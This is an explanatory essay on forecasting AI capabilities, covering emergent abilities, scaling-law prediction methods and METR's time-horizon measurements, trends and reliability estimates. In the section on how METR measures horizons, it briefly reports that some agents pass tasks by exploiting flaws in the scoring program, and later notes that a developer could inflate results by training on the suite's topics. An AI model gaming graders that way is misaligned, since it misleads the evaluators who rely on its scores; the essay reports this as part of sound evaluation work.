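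A smooth underlying quantity doesn't guarantee a predictable score, as some of the sceptics found. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, that share fell to about 40%. A model can give the right answer more probability and still start getting the question wrong, for example if the right answer rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong option rises from 1% to 5%. Switching to the Brier score did little to restore the correlation.

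Whether an ability appears suddenly can also depend on luck in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many small models that, at each size, differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. At many sizes, the models' scores on adding longer numbers than they had trained on split into a high group and a low group. Plotted across sizes, the scores could follow a smooth curve for one starting value and jump suddenly for another. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for ten training runs at each of several sizes. The same capability appeared at different points in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. That study counts a capability as having appeared when the right answer becomes the model's top choice, which is itself an all-or-nothing measure.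 Still, a developer who trains only one model at the largest size can't tell whether a jump came from scale or from a lucky run.

The dispute is partly settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and within single training runs. It leaves open which of these reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing any claimed jump by using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible one.

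### Forecasting a rise before it comes

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) reply to the sceptics in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that a smoother score doesn't help someone who needs the whole answer right. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the same reply in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. If the all-or-nothing score is what matters, the useful question is whether anyone can predict when it will rise.

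Hu and colleagues did this by measuring success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect. They had a small model attempt a question repeatedly, checked each answer automatically, and stopped after *r* successes, usually one or two. If that took *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They capped the attempts at about 100,000, so they could detect rates of around one in 100,000. Stopping at the first success makes the estimate too high on average (for a true rate of 1%, 1/*K* averages about 4.7%), but this matters less when comparing models measured the same way.

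The next step is to fit a curve. If the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, the success rate is roughly

*P*(*N*) = exp(−*cN*^(−*α*)),

where *c* and *α* are constants for the task. Plotting log(−log *P*) against log *N* then gives a straight line, which can be extended to a larger model. Hu and colleagues fitted it to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. They fitted the curve both to the average of each test and to each question separately. For questions too hard for the small models, the second method also used the loss on the correct answer.

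| Test | Measured | Predicted from separate questions | Predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, first model series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 6.550% |
| Short programs, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 5.191% |
| Questions about dates, second series | 0.346% | 0.352% | 0.377% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.261% | 0.311% | 0.238% |

The best of these forecasts was off by 0.05% of the measured value, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The others that used separate questions missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, and the forecasts from averages missed by 9% to 21%. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short distance, since the larger model had just 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit and about 2.6 times the training computation.

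On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success grew faster and faster relative to the formula instead of following the straight line. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and regard it as hard to predict. They prove that if every step of a task follows the formula, success on the whole task slows down relative to it, because the hardest step increasingly limits the result. Multiplying chances over several steps therefore does not explain the acceleration. They suggest instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. A curve based on that idea fitted the data well, but they did not look inside the models to check it.

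Snell and colleagues brought the rise forward instead. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, lets a model start to beat chance at a higher loss than it otherwise would, and more examples shift the bend further. They saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters at many points in its training and fine-tuned each on different amounts of data. To the results they fitted a line that stays flat until the loss falls to a value *E* and then slopes upwards. *E* depends on the number of examples *D*:

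*E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

with *k*, *α* and *C* estimated from the data. Setting *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted bend for a model without fine-tuning. They then compared the prediction with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four benchmarks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the real one. That can be a large error. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2, Snell and colleagues equate 0.15 nats with the difference between 70 billion and about 325 billion parameters. That forecast was for APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of problems. It put the start of real progress between 250 and 500 billion parameters, but the series had no larger model on which to test it. On the original four benchmarks, they could predict successfully from models with about a quarter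 of the necessary training computation for MMLU (4.3 times ahead) and English maths problems (3.9 times), but only 2.3 and 1.9 times ahead for the other two. OpenAI had reported forecasts 1,000 times ahead for GPT-4, but on tasks that smaller models could already do to some extent.

Researchers can also study scaling with public test results, which takes less computation than training new models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of 77 public models on standard benchmarks and found that three combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation. Within each model family, the main combination rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. The paper then fitted an S-shaped curve from these combinations to the score on a harder task. To test this method, it fitted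 the curve to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones, plus 20 released later, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

Four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities followed smooth but steep curves. Adding more models to the chart filled in the gaps that had looked like jumps. On the held-out models, the method's mean squared error was much lower than that of forecasts from training computation alone. The method also extrapolates much further than the other two, since the models used for the fit had no more training computation than Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. But it predicts one score from a model's other scores. Forecasting a model that hasn't been trained yet requires first predicting those other scores from planned computation, which adds its own error.

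### Reinforcement learning and agents

Most of these experiments concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Sudden rises in ability are easier to find in reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a long period with almost no success, followed by an abrupt rise in the share of training problems on which a model passed every test. This happened with models from two families and on tasks ranging from abstract puzzles to code that simulates bouncing balls. In one run, further training made performance collapse.

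*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) mathematically analyzes training with automatically checked answers. When the training mixture contains short and long tasks, the model learns the short ones first. At the next length, it almost never gets every step right, so most of its few rewards come from lucky guesses that teach it nothing useful. Once fully correct attempts are no longer so rare, training reinforces them and the model soon masters that length. Under the theorem's assumptions, this plateau and rapid rise repeat at each increase in length.

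Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo could change the metric without affecting the model, because they were rescoring fixed outputs. In reinforcement learning, the pass mark is also the training signal, so giving partial credit would change what the model learns. An all-or-nothing rule may therefore cause a real jump in ability, not just the appearance of one. Accuracy per step may still rise more smoothly than the pass rate. These curves also show one model over its training time, not successive models. Users see only the finished releases, and if a model went through many such rises on different tasks during training, its average score could still show a gradual gain over the previous release.

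Some of the older findings apply to agents better than others. A strict score will make a smooth gain look sudden on agent tasks, just as it does in arithmetic. Du's loss threshold is much less useful, because reinforcement learning can give different abilities to two models that had the same pretraining loss. Snell and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning would work as well for agents, which must combine many skills. Hu's method becomes expensive. If each attempt costs a dollar, finding a success that occurs once in 100,000 attempts costs $100,000 on average.

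Researchers have had some success forecasting agents' performance from other scores. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's overall results on two early agent benchmarks from its scores on standard benchmarks, using a curve fitted to much weaker models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extends forecasting to harder benchmarks in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. All of these forecasts are of average scores, so even an accurate one does not identify which tasks an agent would complete every time.

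Controlled scaling experiments are good at showing how performance changes as a model grows, because the experimenter can hold the training data, prompts and scoring fixed. But the forecasts of sudden rises mostly concern the low end of performance. Hu's predicted success rates were all below 7%, and Snell's bend marks the point where a model starts to do better than chance. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone needs to know whether it succeeds 95% or 99.9% of the time on their own work, with real tools and files. Finding that out requires testing finished agents on long tasks.

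## Time-horizon tests: how long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time-horizon tests give fully built agents whole tasks to do without help. A success therefore shows that an agent can finish a task unsupervised, at least for the kind of task in the suite. METR states the result as the time humans take to do the tasks, which makes it easy to compare models from different years, but people often misunderstand the number.

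### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts by collecting tasks whose instructions contain everything a newcomer needs and whose results a program can mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours. One is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person nine minutes. Another, which takes 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine learning research.

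Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It asks them to work as fast as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR calls it a two-hour task. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts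 succeeded. Leaving out the failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who gave up might have needed much longer. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Before the main test, METR adjusts each agent's set-up on a small separate group of tasks, so that trivial faults don't count against the model. The agent then attempts each task in the main test six times, with limits on the time and the amount of text the model can process in each run. Some agents pass by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people review these before METR settles their scores.

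Every run counts as either a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. On RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate *p* from the human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The fit supplies two numbers for each agent. One is *h*, the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The other is *β*, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives the 80% horizon:

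*t*₈₀ = *h* × 4^(−1/*β*).

In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. At that value, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of two hours and would finish about 36% of 20-hour tasks. Ord's original half-life model predicts that it would finish 25% of them.

The curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. This is only roughly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time goes from two minutes to 30.

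### Whose hours they are

The hours in a ten-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need for the task, not the time an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer steps and write code more quickly. An agent might therefore finish a ten-hour task in two hours. Running all night on a job that a person could do in 20 minutes would not lengthen an agent's horizon.

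The people whose times set the horizon are also new to the project. METR compared how long contractors and the staff who maintained its code needed to make a small set of real changes to that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. At that ratio, an agent with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a fix that takes a maintainer between 33 minutes and two hours. A company that compares the published horizon with the time its own experienced staff need will greatly overestimate what the agent can do.

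### How fast horizons have grown

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Across the 12 leading models in the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate.

METR was more confident in this growth rate than in any single model's horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the slope of the trend will hardly change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that changing the treatment of the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

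Part of the growth seems to have come from better recovery after mistakes. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of its failed runs, the GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this in only two. o1 most often failed by giving up too early, which happened in half of its failed runs, though those runs were on harder tasks.

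The rate may have changed around 2024. o3 already lay significantly above the long-run trend. In January 2026, METR published METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with a suite of 228 tasks, and estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The estimated doubling time depends on both the suite and the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
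| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row doesn't show the full effect of the new suite, because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the second row, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new suite. The difference comes from the new tasks rather than new progress in AI. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But on both suites, growth is faster when the trend line starts in a later year, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics.

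The suite is weakest on its longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in that release, METR gave a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over 12. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

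On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate or uncertainty interval for the work-week figure, and notes that most human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

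A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on the January release, gives the same annual figure. In January, METR had estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days that includes the November figure. That figure is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for models since 2024. The update therefore supports the faster trend of recent years but gives no sign of further acceleration.

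The seven-month trend, however, has proved too slow. Extended from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it gives a horizon of about 12 hours by November 2026, less than a third of a 40-hour week. The 2025 paper projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

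### A forecast that looked wrong within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted this growth through the end of the year. The best model METR had measured so far was Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set a higher median forecast of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

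In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) says that Cotra's forecast from seven weeks earlier already looked "much too conservative", and gives a new guess for the end of the year of over 100 hours on tasks like METR's.

Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was more than twice as long. That could have been a jump in ability, a sign that the trend was faster than Cotra had assumed, or a lucky measurement. The following table shows what each of METR's trends would have predicted, starting from Opus 4.5:

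| Doubling time | After 2.5 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 7 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days | 8 hours | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 10 hours | 92 hours |
| Reported | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about a work week |

The February result was above all three predictions, but its interval includes all three and extends down to the horizon of Opus 4.5. The intervals exaggerate the doubt about whether Opus 4.6 was better, since both models attempted mostly the same tasks and an error in a task's length affects both. How much better it was in hours is at least as uncertain as the intervals suggest, because that depends on a handful of long tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. If a few of those tasks were actually six or 15 hours long, the estimate would change substantially.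 Errors in the analysis can also affect the estimate. METR first listed Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, and in March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

Later models provide a better test of whether the February result was a jump. If the horizon had kept doubling about every 65 days, as the reported values for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply, it would have reached some 260 hours by late November. METR instead reported a work week, much closer to the 37 hours predicted by a doubling time of 131 days. The true pace was probably a little faster than that, because the models METR tested had come out somewhat before its report. The February result therefore seems to reflect a faster trend than the one Cotra started from, plus a high measurement or a model that arrived slightly early, with little sign of a jump. However, METR had changed its tasks by November, and the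 error in comparing the two suites could be larger than the differences between these trends.

The original forecast also looks better now than it did in March. A 40-hour week is at Cotra's 80th percentile, so the outcome is surprising but within the stated range. No published measurement yet supports the revised guess of over 100 hours. A smooth trend was a useful predictor here, provided the forecaster picked the right stretch of history to extend. Over a single year, the three trends in the table differ by almost a factor of five.

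Cotra also doubted that human hours would remain a good measure of difficulty. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to split, and one that takes several years nearly always has to be split. Very long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it. Longer projects would then need more agents but not better ones. This would be a threshold in how people can use agents, and it wouldn't be visible in a steady horizon trend.

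Cotra thinks dividing a long project among agents probably won't fully work. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that can be done without understanding the whole could itself take two months. The agents would also have to notice when a finished piece was wrong, and dividing a long task into checked stretches has the same problem. Tom, a colleague of Cotra's, has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need.

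### From clean tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. The instructions are complete, nothing changes while the agent works, and a program scores the result. To measure how much this helps agents, METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But their performance improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. These results cast more doubt on how long the time horizon is than on how fast it is growing. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, though, so the results are weak evidence about work where nobody can write the test in advance.

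The measured time horizon also depends on how the work is graded. Automatic tests check only what whoever wrote them thought of, so a program can pass every test and still be sent back by a colleague because it is badly documented, hard to maintain or inconsistent with the rest of the code. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. Judging the whole is usually more relevant to someone deciding whether to stop checking an agent's output, and a horizon based on automatic scores will be too long for that purpose.

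A different benchmark can also give a different rate of growth, even within software. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on its own tasks for models from 2024. The difference may come from how SWE-bench's task lengths are set, which is by estimating how long a maintainer would need. Those estimates may be especially far below a newcomer's time on the easy problems. That would exaggerate the gap in length between easy and hard problems and make the same progress look faster.

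METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If horizons grow tenfold per year, a field with horizons a tenth as long as software's is one year behind, and one with horizons a thousandth as long is three years behind. Agents would then start finishing day-long tasks at different times in different fields, even if every field followed the same smooth trend.

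The trend may not hold in fields where a program can't check the answers. Developers have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply when a program can mark each attempt. For this reason, Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to other kinds of work.

METR's November update included some work of this kind. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", so the bar was presumably lower than usefulness. METR could see this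 improvement only because its staff graded the designs on a finer scale, since a count of useful designs would have been zero in both years. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that a long horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee good judgment in research, but there are too few of them to show how fast judgment is improving. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that test research judgment to remain hard to establish. One reason is that experts have to read and grade every attempt, which is expensive, whereas a program can grade a thousand runs overnight.

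Tests on real office work give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index.

How much this gap delays a crossing depends on whether the gap stays the same size. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those for OpenAI's internal work, though the METR figures come from models' ECI scores, not measured runs. If both horizons grow tenfold a year, real work lags the benchmark by about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the lag each year, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to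 October than the extrapolations did. METR's comparison of messy and clean tasks suggests that the gap is not widening, but it covers only models up to early 2025 and tasks that a program could score.

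## What time-horizon data say about high reliability and the speed of a crossing

METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, but someone who wants to stop checking an agent's work often needs a much higher rate. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original horizon paper, writes in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026) that when errors have serious consequences and results are hard to verify, some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

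METR does not report a 99% horizon for practical reasons. It would need many more tasks, and most of them would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Kwa estimates that each range of task lengths would need about 300 highly varied tasks, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly marked. If a fault made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could complete more than 98% of them, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

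Faults on that scale have occurred. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR identified seven problematic tasks in a suite of 170, or about 4%. Leaving them out raised the model's 50% horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR found these tasks by reading failed runs, so it would have missed any fault that let an agent pass.

METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the published 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar. Their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. Kwa cautions that the 80% figure is not a fully independent estimate. Better results on very hard tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

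### Extrapolating to 99%

GPT-5's results show how much a 99% horizon would depend on the choice of curve. In August 2025, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A LessWrong thread by tdko gives intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the numbers that follow are only a worked example.

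On METR's logistic curve, the 99% horizon is *h* × 99^(−1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.81, which gives a 99% horizon of 29 seconds. The constant-hazard model, with a half-life of 137 minutes, gives two minutes. Other curves give still shorter times. Several of these curves come from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 METR note in which the statistician Alexander Barry tried about a dozen ways of fitting the data.

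| Curve | GPT-5's 99% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 minutes |
| Logistic (METR's choice) | 29 seconds |
| Logistic, with at least 0.5% failures at every length | 14 seconds |
| Weibull | 14 seconds |
| Cauchy, which allows for more failures on very easy tasks | practically zero |

All of these curves except constant hazard pass through both of GPT-5's published horizons. Constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 25, but that is well inside the measured horizon's interval. The measurements are also uncertain. The logistic curve would give a 99% horizon of about five seconds if both published horizons were at the bottom of their intervals, and almost two and a half minutes if both were at the top.

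A user would notice less difference between the two models than the table suggests. On two-minute tasks, the constant-hazard model predicts one failure in 100 and the logistic model predicts about three. Telling those rates apart takes many short tasks, but METR built its suite mainly to find the length at which agents start to fail.

### How long a crossing takes

The same curves show how quickly agents should go from usually failing at tasks of a given length to usually completing them. With GPT-5's slope, an agent completes 20% of two-hour tasks when its 50% horizon is 22 minutes, and 80% when its 50% horizon is 11 hours. The horizon must therefore grow by a factor of 16^(1/*β*), or about 30, which is just under five doublings. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November, this takes about 18 months. Under constant hazard, the horizon has to grow only about sevenfold, which takes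 about ten months.

| Change in success rate at one task length | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 4.9 doublings, 18 months | 2.9 doublings, 10 months |
| 10% to 90% | 7.8 doublings, 28 months | 4.4 doublings, 16 months |
| 80% to 99% | 5.7 doublings, 20 months | 4.5 doublings, 16 months |

Developers release new models every few months, so none of these changes would happen within a single release. Raising the success rate from 80% to 99% also takes longer than raising it from 20% to 80%. Agents could therefore complete most tasks of a given length for well over a year before anyone could safely leave a randomly chosen task of that length unchecked.

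The logistic figures depend on the slope staying the same as models improve. Barry found some support for this assumption. A version of METR's curve with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard version, which fits a separate slope to each model.

These times describe an average over very different tasks, and success on a narrow class of similar tasks can rise much faster. Suppose two-hour tasks come in eight equally common kinds, each requiring twice the horizon of the one before, and agents go from 20% to 80% success on any one kind in a single doubling, or 3.6 months. The average over all eight kinds would then take 4.8 doublings, or 17 months, to rise from 20% to 80%, almost exactly what GPT-5's slope implies. A firm whose work is all of one kind would see agents go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within a few months, while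 the average for two-hour tasks rose by only about 12 percentage points.

### Evidence that tasks change one at a time

If tasks of the same length differ this much, repeated runs of one task should usually have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian checked this in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if length alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent.

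Many of those sets come from tasks that were far too easy or too hard for the model, where runs would agree under any theory. GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon are therefore better evidence. It passed about a third of these tasks in all six runs and failed another third in all six. If it had had an even chance of passing each task, all six runs would have agreed only about 3% of the time.

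GPT-5's half-minute 99% horizon applies to a task picked at random from METR's suite, but the agent passed all six runs on some tasks of around two hours. A user who could identify such tasks in advance might be able to delegate work far longer than the 99% horizon, though six runs are too few to prove 99% reliability.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs by one model on one task tend to succeed or fail together, even after adjusting for how hard the task is for models in general. Each model has its own strengths and weaknesses across tasks, so a single ranking from easy to hard can't fully predict which tasks the next model will complete.

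Success rates on individual tasks can change a great deal between consecutive releases. Barry lists the six public tasks in METR's suite that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Two and a half months later, Opus 4.6 still failed one of them every time but did much better on the other five. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a task about training a small chat model, and from 0% to 83% on one about finding a formula to fit data. Barry chose these tasks to explain an unusually large gain, so success rates probably change more slowly on a typical task.

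They also show how a few tasks can move a horizon. Removing the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and Barry notes that the model is good at this type of optimisation problem in general. An earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), pointed out that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time. With so few tasks, one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon, and a developer could get them by training on the suite's main topics, machine learning and cybersecurity.

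### Why ten times the horizon is not always the same gain

Nguyen and Fithian fitted two statistical models that drop METR's assumption that a task's difficulty is linear in the logarithm of the time it takes humans. The first model replaces the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can flatten or steepen but never falls. All AI models share the same spline, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

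Their second model uses item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model together. The log-odds of success are

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *βθ*,

where *α* is the AI model's ability, *θ* is the task's difficulty and *β* is a slope common to all models. A task's difficulty is the value the spline predicts from its human time, plus one adjustment for the family of similar tasks it belongs to and another for the task itself. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty.

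Nguyen and Fithian compared both statistical models with the single-slope version of METR's curve on task families left out of the fit. Both did better on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the three curves almost coincide, so the new method adds little information about how long their horizons are.

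The spline is nearly flat between two minutes and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. An agent's success rate is therefore about the same on three-minute tasks as on half-hour ones, so a small gain in ability can lift it above 50% across that whole range and increase the horizon tenfold. Another tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, takes a much larger gain in ability. The horizon can therefore jump without a jump in ability, much as a strict pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden.

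METR's published chart seems largely free of this distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's figures, the two agreed almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than METR's figures agreed with the spline-based horizons. They suggest that METR's straight-line method may in effect measure ability. If so, the steady trend on the chart reflects a steady rise in ability, even where the stated hours are wrong.

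Nobody knows the shape of the spline beyond about 30 hours, where METR's older suite ended. It may have another flat stretch, as it would if Cotra is right that very long projects are mostly collections of tasks of a few weeks each. Horizons would then shoot up when agents reached that stretch. If they reached a steep stretch, horizons would seem to stall while ability kept growing.

### Uncertain hours and modelling choices

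The human times behind the chart are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data are often partly error. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. Barry considers the method very uncertain and can't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler found that a different correction, accounting for people's failed attempts, raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

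Noisy task times also make a crossing look slower than it is. Some tasks labelled as two hours long really take one hour and others take four, so the success rate at two hours averages over tasks of different true lengths, which makes the fitted curve too flat. For tasks of the same true length, going from 20% to 80% success would therefore take less than the 18 months calculated from GPT-5's published slope.

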